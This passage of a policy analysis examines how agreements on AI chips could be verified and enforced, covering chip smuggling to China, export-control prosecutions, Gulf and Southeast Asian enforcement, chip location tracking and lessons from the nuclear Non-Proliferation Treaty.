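Counting chips is enough for an agreement that denies them to a rival altogether. An agreement that allows chips but limits their use also requires checking what they are used for. One method is to keep accounts of computing time, a little like accounts of nuclear material. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95 percent of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. The operator then has to show that this is too little for a forbidden training run.

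Inspectors could check the operator's records by re-running part of the declared work and comparing results. Both sides would have to trust the computers used for this, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips would have fast links to each other but a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a finished model's answers but would be too slow for the group to join a large training run.

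Inspectors could not easily account for model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Material accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because the plant then holds less than its records show. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the same check would find nothing missing. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a closely watched data centre, which relies more on preventing theft than on detecting it.

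Algorithms are even harder to control, since researchers carry them in their heads and publish many of them. As algorithms improve, any fixed limit on computing power also goes out of date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a limit would have to fall by seven-eighths in two years to keep out models with the same performance. A limit on plutonium does not need this kind of revision, because eight kilograms will be about as dangerous in 2050 as they are now.

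### Proposals for an AI agency

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI. This agency would inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power and restrict their use. They conceded that nobody yet knew how to make such AI safe, so the agency would have no proven safety standard to apply.

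Later proposals cover punishment in more detail. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whole countries instead of individual companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The 2025 proposal for an NPT for AI, introduced in the discussion of suppliers' incentives, would also have an international agency certify each country's regulation of advanced AI. Countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips.

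Under the plan proposed by Trager and colleagues, suppliers could withhold chips without asking Russia or China, so the agency would not depend on the Security Council as the IAEA does. But the suppliers would have to keep refusing to sell, so the agency would depend on the kind of denial agreement it was meant to strengthen. The plan also covers only civilian AI, which leaves out the uses that worry rival militaries most.

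The 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence is more ambitious. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked chips and checked how they were being used. The draft says this would be technically feasible if governments adopted it now, but that the political will doesn't exist and advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

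Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are hopeful for a different reason. They say a cheat would have to defeat six largely independent checks on AI development, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. But they warn that engineers haven't yet built or tested much of the technology. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of their methods need years of development, though they expect physical inspections to fill many of the gaps if governments want an agreement badly enough. That assumes a lot, since a government that wanted an agreement that badly would also be less likely to cheat on it.

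### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it requires. A state has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but a rival that learns too much can use the information against it. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely accept, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would gain from having fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

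Iraq had reason to worry about inspectors. In January 1999, a month after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iran now makes a similar complaint. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran told the agency that nobody must disclose or misuse what inspectors learn. This argument is useful to a state that may be hiding uranium, but a state with nothing to hide would also fear giving its enemies a list of targets.

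In the repeated game, an 11 percent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating when T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and d = 0.9. Suppose that inspections also reduce the state's payoff by 1 point in every year the agreement lasts. Keeping the agreement is then worth less, so the required chance of detection rises to about 15 percent. If inspections reduce the payoff by 3 points, it rises to 44 percent. At 4 points, the state does as well without the agreement, and even certain detection would not deter cheating. More intrusive inspections therefore help only if they raise the chance of detection by more than they raise the chance required to deter cheating.

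In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe explain why arms control agreements are harder to reach for some technologies than for others. One factor is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. If it is used widely, those closer inspections expose many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe compared modern weapons technologies and found that agreements were hardest to reach when both problems occurred together.

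AI seems to have both problems, because the same chips can train a chatbot or a targeting system, and a data centre may hold the secrets of hundreds of companies. An American inspector who could confirm what a Chinese data centre was training would learn a great deal about China's AI industry, and a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would learn a great deal about America's. Some proposed chip technology would reveal only whether the operator had obeyed the rule, but both governments would then have to trust the chip, the company that designed it and the factory that made it.

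A chip denial agreement mostly avoids this trade-off. If China may not have a chip at all, inspectors only need to know where the chip is, not what it is doing. They would also be inspecting friendly countries, which worry more about commercial secrets than about air strikes. Such worries can be manageable. In 2004 Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels to protect their design, and the agency agreed on another way to check the plant. The trade-off returns when suppliers allow some uses and not others. The American rule of November 2026 does this for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and an inspector would have to see the data centres' customer records to check compliance.

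### Do inspectors make states comply?

States under stronger inspections generally comply better, but states choose how much inspection to accept. A state with nothing to hide gives up little by signing the Additional Protocol, which a state with a secret programme has strong reason to refuse. The 75 states in which the agency is confident that all nuclear material is in peaceful use might have complied even under far weaker inspections.

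South Africa is the clearest case of a government's decision to disarm making effective inspection possible. It dismantled its six nuclear bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, and admitted to them in 1993. The government then opened its records and sites so that inspectors could confirm the programme was over.

Iraq after 1991 is the best evidence for the opposite view. Its government didn't want inspectors but had to accept them after losing a war. The inspectors found and destroyed most of the nuclear programme, and after the American invasion of 2003 nobody found evidence that Iraq had rebuilt it. But sanctions and the threat of bombing backed the inspectors, so their own contribution is hard to isolate. In March 2003 the agency's head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States invaded within two weeks, which shows other states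 that passing an inspection may not protect them.

Iran's conduct after the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 helps separate the effect of inspections from the effect of rewards for complying. Inspectors kept the same powers, so Iran's chance of getting caught hardly changed, but its reward for complying fell. Iran began openly exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and reduced the inspectors' powers only in 2021.

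The most important disagreements about chipmaking machines concern activity that isn't secret. Washington already knows that Dutch and Japanese engineers service advanced Chinese factories and that the Netherlands has licensed older immersion machines for China, so an inspectorate would discover nothing new about either. It could help establish whether a particular machine had gone missing or whether an importing state's chips were still in their racks, but it couldn't settle what the Dutch had promised in 2023.

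## Chip smuggling, national enforcement and the promises of importing states

An importing state can intend to keep its promise and still lose chips to China, because smugglers hide their activity and the state may have too few officials to detect it. Washington sees the same missing chips whether smugglers fooled the government or the government chose to ignore the smuggling. To tell which happened, Washington has to know where chips leave the lawful supply chain and what the government could have done about it.

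### How a chip reaches a restricted buyer

Most of Nvidia's advanced chips leave Taiwan for companies such as Super Micro Computer of California, which build them into servers. Data centre operators buy the servers, sometimes through distributors. A chip can be diverted at several points, and a different office or company is best placed to notice at each one.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Who is best placed to notice |
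|---|---|---|
| Sale | The buyer is a shell company with no use for the chips | The seller, and the licensing office if the sale needs a licence |
| Transport | The paperwork gives a false destination or cargo | Customs in the exporting and transit countries |
| Installation | The servers never reach the data centre, or leave it later | Visiting American inspectors and the host government |
| Use | A restricted company rents the chips over the internet | The data centre operator |
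| Resale in China | Brokers sell the chips on | Hardly anyone outside China, since Chinese law allows the sale |

Until November 2026, a company in Singapore or Malaysia could usually buy advanced chips without a licence unless its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. American officials therefore didn't normally examine an apparently independent buyer before the chips shipped, which left that check to the seller, who stood to profit from the sale.

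### How many chips leaked

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. If the median is right, smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models, though estimates range from 1 to 40 percent.

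The main revision since then is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would have provided most of that total.

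Epoch reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts with diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China's unofficial market by how much each one sells. Epoch ran many simulations with different values for each uncertain quantity. The median was about 530,000 for the estimate based on diversions and 700,000 for the one based on resales.

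Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose that chips equivalent to 130,000 H100s from the known cases really reached China. The true total is 520,000 if investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, 1.3 million if they find a tenth, and about 160,000 if they find four-fifths. Epoch uses a median detection rate of about 25 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is no direct evidence on the rate for chips.

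Two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and one concerning Megaspeed, also account for almost 90 percent of the alleged diversions. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch cites. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but the difference between the two counts doesn't establish that.

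An analyst at ChinaTalk produced a third estimate, of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are not fully independent, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch based its model of the resale market on CNAS's method. A mistake by CNAS could therefore affect all three.

Licensed sales could soon outweigh smuggling. The Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. If most of them were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, it approved more computing power in six months than Epoch thinks smugglers delivered in two years. However, China's import restrictions kept out many of the approved chips.

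### The prosecutions

By December 2026 the US Justice Department had five cases against 14 people over Nvidia equipment bound for China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The largest began in March, when prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence to China* (2026), prosecutors allege in the indictment that two of the three had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that servers worth at least $510 million then went to China. Epoch interprets other passages of the indictment to mean that more than half of the servers went there.

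Prosecutors say the conspirators deceived the people who were supposed to catch them. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. According to the indictment, these were dummies, and the real servers had already gone to China. That December some of the conspirators allegedly swapped serial-number labels the night before a Commerce Department inspection. The contractor pleaded guilty in November 2026 and agreed to testify if asked. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager is still at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro itself or Nvidia.

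Other cases are smaller. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people over hundreds of Nvidia chips that they allegedly bought through a front company called Janford Realtor. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that the sellers received payment by wire transfer from China. *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* (NDTV Profit) describes a California man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024.

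The Justice Department announced a third, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. The smuggling case involved Nvidia H200s. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that President Trump said on the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

Taiwan has started prosecuting too. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and Super Micro employees, in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls it the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China.

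If the allegations are true, several of the largest leaks started inside the United States. The Super Micro servers were assembled there and left through American customs. Like Iraq's purchases from American and West German suppliers, they got past a government that wanted to stop them.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips by renting computing time at a data centre in another country. American law generally allowed this before November 2026, so it wasn't leakage, and Epoch's estimate excludes it. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, projects that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

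Renting makes evidence about smuggling harder to interpret. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. Even if he is right, the companies could have trained the models lawfully on rented chips in a data centre in Malaysia.

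The November rule's limit on computing power for Chinese companies also covers indirect customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter may need a licence if the data centre's customer is a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one. Splitting the work between connected sites doesn't avoid the limit. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

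Exporters have to get information from the data centre's operator about who owns and controls its customers. If the operator can't or won't provide it, Commerce presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use. This gives exporters a strong reason to ask, but the operator earns money from the customers it is supposed to screen. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. It is too early to know how many will apply.

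### How many people are checking

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, had 500 to 600 employees in 2024 and a budget of $191 million. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026. The servers in the Super Micro indictment were worth more than ten times the 2026 budget.

BIS handles around 40,000 licence applications a year, for goods ranging from machine tools to satellite parts. In 2023 it completed about 1,500 end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign company to see whether the goods are where they should be. Only about a dozen of its officers were based abroad, and the one in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS can ask other American diplomats to make visits, but they may not know how to tell a working AI server from a dummy.

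Comparable figures for importing states are hard to find. Singapore Customs and Malaysia's trade ministry handle strategic goods alongside much other work, so their total staff numbers are a poor guide to how many people look for chips.

A licence requirement partly makes up for a shortage of inspectors, because the exporter has to satisfy BIS before the chips leave. Without the requirement, BIS has to discover the problem afterwards, in another country. But BIS needs staff to read the applications. The November rule added applications for five countries, and only Congress can fund more staff.

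### The Gulf states' bargains

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to build some of the world's largest data centres, which they can't do without American chips. Both have also done business with Huawei, so Washington asked them to distance themselves from Chinese suppliers as well as guard the chips.

The best-known promises came from companies. G42, the UAE's main AI company, told American lawmakers around 2024 that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. Humain, its Saudi rival, has publicly promised not to buy from Huawei. G42 is hard to separate from the UAE government because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser.

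In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, allowing each the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, the companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the agreements between the governments contain terms against diversion to adversaries. The detailed conditions are secret, and there appears to be no public count of how many of these chips had arrived by late 2026, so outsiders cannot verify whether either side has kept its commitments.

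In July 2026, the BIS rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gave the UAE much better terms by moving it into the group of America's most trusted trading partners. UAE government agencies, eight large American technology companies and those companies' local subsidiaries can now receive advanced chips without a licence. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence unless BIS approves them after reviewing their past compliance.

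G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 were approved for 270 days. By 6 April 2027 they must either become American companies or apply to stay on the list, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains. An American company must obey American law directly, and American courts can reach its managers and assets. If G42 became one, Washington would depend less on the UAE government keeping its word.

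BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. The rule describes the country as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, but gives no inspection results or figures on diverted goods. It also praises the UAE for helping in an American military operation and investing over $1 trillion in the United States. The military help and investments seem at least as important to the decision as the quality of the UAE's customs service. The rule gave no benefits to Saudi Arabia.

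#### The nuclear model

The United States has long sold nuclear technology on similar conditions. Under section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, it can export reactors and fuel only to a country that has signed a cooperation agreement. A buyer without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material and promise not to use American supplies for a bomb. It needs American consent before it re-exports them, enriches the uranium further or separates plutonium from the used fuel. If it tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of everything it supplied.

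The UAE signed one of the strictest of these agreements in 2009. It gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory and brought the Additional Protocol into force. It has since built four reactors at Barakah, with a South Korean company as the main contractor, and nobody has credibly accused it of breaking the deal. The UAE can therefore keep a demanding promise in return for technology, although it had no enrichment programme to give up. The agreement also lets it ask for better terms if the United States gives them to another country in the Middle East.

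The chip bargains copy the nuclear agreement's requirement for consent to re-export, but few of its provisions for checking compliance. The nuclear agreement is public, Congress had a chance to block it, and inspectors from an international agency visit the reactors. The chip terms are mostly secret, and the supplier does its own checking.

Chips also lose their value much faster than reactors do. Demanding the return of a five-year-old chip would be a weak punishment, but data centre operators have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive. If the United States is still willing to punish a buyer, it can refuse the next shipment.

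### Malaysia and Singapore

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice from anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin or moving them through the country. According to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025), the trade ministry wanted to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to its list of strategic goods. Malaysian officials decide whether to grant the permit, so The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* slightly overstates the rule's effect when it says the rule effectively makes Malaysia an extension of American export controls.

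The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia but not chips that Chinese companies rent inside the country. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and some of that business depends on Chinese customers. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the new American rule. The Vanguard USA reports that he had already said operators would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

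The electricity figures could help inspectors decide which sites to visit. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 such servers under heavy load would need around 10 megawatts. If a site had declared 1,000 servers and never drew more than 2 megawatts, an inspector would have a good reason to visit. But Malaysia doesn't seem to have published how many permits it has granted or refused, so there is no good way to judge how strictly it applies its rule.

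Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' export controls and has promised only to act against companies that use Singapore to get around them or that break its own laws. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up with their servers. Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore regardless of American export controls on the chips. Malaysia opened its own investigation because the servers had gone there.

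Singapore's customs officers can't inspect many of the chips sold through Singapore. In 2025 the country accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 percent of its chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says most of the rest never enter the country because the seller ships them straight to their destination. Officers in Singapore can examine the contracts for these sales but not the chips themselves. Wong says the government knows exactly how data centres deploy the chips that do enter, and he has offered to help American officials check.

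Megaspeed is the best test of that cooperation so far. Singapore's police and customs opened an investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. In June they worked with the United States to inspect the company, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on its trade blacklist until November 2026, 17 months later. Washington was slower than Singapore to act in public, though a full account of the case may show that Singapore missed something.

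Washington cited a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to justify that month's new licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments, but no Singaporean or Malaysian company got the automatic approval that the UAE's G42 has. It would be hard to explain this difference by good enforcement alone, since Singapore had a public record of investigations, while the evidence for the UAE's enforcement was mostly American praise.

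When American officials review licences, they will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS, according to ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. That gives governments a reason to hire inspectors. Commerce also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. But if officials judge tolerance by the number of known cases, they will penalise governments that investigate, because those governments will find more smuggling than governments that don't look for it.

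### Unable or unwilling?

The same question came up with nuclear technology in two of the same countries. In October 2003 investigators stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, and they had travelled through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the UAE had a modern law controlling such exports.

The Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of materials and equipment for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The UAE passed an export control law in 2007. Malaysia passed one in 2010, which is the legal basis for its 2025 chip permits.

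In *Complying by Denying* (2011), Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth examined whether governments' interest in complying or their capacity to do so explained why some states adopted the controls that Resolution 1540 required and others didn't. They found that capacity was an important part of the explanation. This supports the managerial view of Chayes and Chayes that states often break their obligations because they can't meet them. It also suggests that legal advice and training for officials can do some good where threats would not.

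Capacity is difficult to measure, so researchers usually rely on substitutes such as national income or ratings of a country's bureaucracy. But rich countries with good bureaucracies also tend to make more sensitive goods and to want access to American technology, so these measures may partly reflect their interests. Export control laws are also weak evidence of capacity, because a country can pass one without inspecting any containers.

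Resolution 1540 also required little of most countries, since few had companies making centrifuge parts. Downs and colleagues would call it a shallow commitment for those states, and capacity should matter most when states have little reason to refuse. Malaysia took six years to pass an export control law that would have reduced its trade very little, so it is doubtful that capacity alone caused the delay. It has far more to lose by turning away Chinese customers for its data centres.

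By offering help, Washington could learn more about why Malaysia's enforcement falls short. If the problem is a lack of inspectors, Malaysia will probably welcome American money and training for them, and inspections should increase. If it accepts the help and its data centres still can't account for their chips, lack of capacity becomes a much less convincing excuse.

### Would tracking chips make up for weak administration?

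A government with few inspectors might prefer chips whose location it can check remotely. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a known place. A signal sent from Singapore through optical fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds to reach Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, and return. A chip across the strait in southern Malaysia could respond within a few milliseconds. Somebody could make a chip seem further away by delaying its response, but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick response is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has extracted its secret key.

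Such a system would have helped against the deception that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. A dummy server has no key, so it would fail the check whatever label was on its case. The check would also take seconds, while Super Micro's staff had to travel to Southeast Asia to count servers.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips. That December, Nvidia said it had developed software that could show customers where their chips were, but it made the software optional, so a smuggler would decline it.

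CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes tracking chips in transit instead. The US government would certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, with tagged shipments and digital documents that are harder to forge. This relies on fewer new features inside the chip, but it protects a shipment only until delivery. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went to China after reaching a buyer.

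Officials would also have to act on the alerts. Suppose a million chips abroad report their location, and each month one in a thousand goes silent because of a fault or a network problem. That makes 12,000 alerts a year, compared with the roughly 1,500 checks that BIS completed in 2023 for all controlled goods. One visit could settle many alerts, since data centres house many chips together, but BIS would still need permission to enter and a host government willing to prosecute if the chips were missing. Location checks would not detect remote rental, because a chip in Malaysia reports the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen.

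## What the nuclear treaty achieved and how far its record applies to AI

Tracking chips is worth the expense only if agreements to withhold technology can change what governments do. The best evidence comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Its record looks good. In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

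Kennedy's warning is a weak baseline, though, because a forecast can be wrong for reasons unrelated to a treaty. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists eight countries that Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought might acquire the bomb by 1973. Four (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built one. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, did not, and all joined the NPT. The treaty may have led them to give up the bomb, or they may have joined because they had already decided against it. Sweden had largely abandoned its programme by the time it signed.

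### Which members did the treaty hold back?

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* groups members' reasons for joining the treaty into three types. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by joining and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Ireland, which had campaigned for such a treaty and was the first to ratify it, was probably one of them.

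Other countries wanted the bomb but joined reluctantly, because their allies pressed them, they wanted reactors, or they feared becoming outcasts. Inspections and the threat of sanctions then held them back. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure, while it was working towards a weapon.

Still other states joined under one government and were later ruled by another that regretted it. Iran ratified in 1970 under the Shah, nine years before the revolution, though it is an imperfect example because the Shah may also have wanted the option of a bomb. A government in this position can legally withdraw, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans to countries that might stop it by force.

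The nuclear treaty doesn't change Ireland's behaviour, because Ireland doesn't want a bomb, but it may change the behaviour of a state that joined reluctantly or came to regret joining. Outsiders can't reliably tell these members apart, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to act as if it doesn't.

A simple comparison of members with non-members can therefore mislead badly. Suppose 20 countries out of 100 want the bomb, and each of those 20 has a 10 percent chance of pursuing it in a given year, whether or not it has joined the treaty. The other 80 all join, and so do 10 of the 20. On average, one of the 90 members pursues the bomb each year, or 1.1 percent, compared with one of the 10 non-members, or 10 percent. The treaty appears to cut the risk by almost nine-tenths, even though it has no effect in this example.

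Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using data from 1970 to 2000. They estimated how willing each country was to join the NPT in each year, then matched members with non-members that had similar estimates and resembled them in other measured ways. Among the matched countries, members had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for non-members.

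To explain the whole gap, a hidden desire for nuclear weapons would have to be about six times as common among the non-members as among the members matched with them. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks also suggest that a missing variable would need a large effect to reverse their finding. But governments do hide this desire. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the treaty largely to keep their nuclear options open, and it is hard to find members that resemble them.

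The comparison might also understate the treaty's effect. If Washington pressed hardest for membership from the countries it most suspected of seeking a bomb, members' record would look worse as a result. The treaty also requires members to demand safeguards on the nuclear material and equipment they export, which makes it harder for countries that never joined to build a bomb.

Other studies are less favourable. Of the 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, CSIS counts six that found less proliferation among treaty members and seven that found mixed results or no significant relationship. Nuclear programmes are secret, so researchers disagree about when many of them began and ended. So few programmes have succeeded that reclassifying a handful of events can also change a study's conclusion.

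Better data might not settle the matter either. The ideal experiment would rerun history without the treaty, which is impossible. The next best would assign membership at random, but leaders choose whether to join. CSIS suggests that this may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified" question, one that the available evidence can't answer however carefully anyone analyses it. CSIS still considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible so far.

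The treaty probably held some countries back, but how much is much less certain. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of American power. If American pressure led South Korea both to ratify the treaty and to stop its weapons programme, a statistical model may wrongly attribute the programme's end to the treaty.

### Treaties that screen and treaties that constrain

The same problem affects research on treaties in general. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that accepting the article made governments more likely to keep payments free. Von Stein re-examined the case in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) and tried to account for the unobserved reasons why governments had accepted the article. She concluded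 that the legal commitment had little effect of its own and mostly screened for governments that were going to comply anyway.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a government may sign a treaty because it expects to comply, and that the treaty may still restrain it when circumstances change. They also objected that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about factors nobody has measured. In their own analysis, selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results.

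Neither side's method can settle the argument. Matching similar countries, as Fuhrmann and Lupu did, removes only the differences that researchers have measured. A model that corrects for unmeasured differences requires an assumption about them, and its results may depend on that assumption.

It is also hard to tell whether the agreements on chips changed what states did. The Netherlands had refused to send China EUV machines since 2019, so its continued refusal after the 2023 understanding is hardly evidence that the understanding constrained it. The restrictions on immersion machines are better evidence, because they stopped sales that Dutch law had allowed, but the Dutch might have adopted them without a promise.

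A government that regrets its promise can also abandon the 2023 understanding more easily than the NPT, because there are no inspectors to expel.

### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members usually meet every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), the United States and Iran had clashed since the opening. The United States called Iran a "prolific treaty violator", while Iran said American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites were unlawful. The conference's president didn't say who had blocked the document.

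Negotiators had already weakened the text a great deal. The first draft mentioned Iran's "non-compliance", but a version from the last day said only that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, and even that sentence was still in dispute. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators also removed an expression of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, which had limited their arsenals until it expired in February.

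The failure is weak evidence of whether most members are keeping their promises, because adopting a document requires consensus and one country out of 191 can block it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue, and argues that these meetings shouldn't focus on such issues. Neither failure led to a wave of withdrawals, and a failed conference doesn't release any member from the treaty.

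The treaty's record is more informative about enforcement. The IAEA's board had found Iran in non-compliance the year before, yet the treaty's members couldn't agree to repeat that finding, even in a document that carried no penalty. The dispute also went beyond Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear technology, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

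### How nuclear weapons and AI differ

Differences between nuclear technology and AI limit how far the NPT's record applies to AI. The table compares them on eight features that affect how easily governments can keep an agreement to withhold the technology.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on AI compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Dozens of exporting states | A few firms at each critical step | Easier |
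| Visibility | Specialised plants, radioactive traces | Large machines and data centres are visible, but single chips and models are easy to hide | Easier for machines, harder for the rest |
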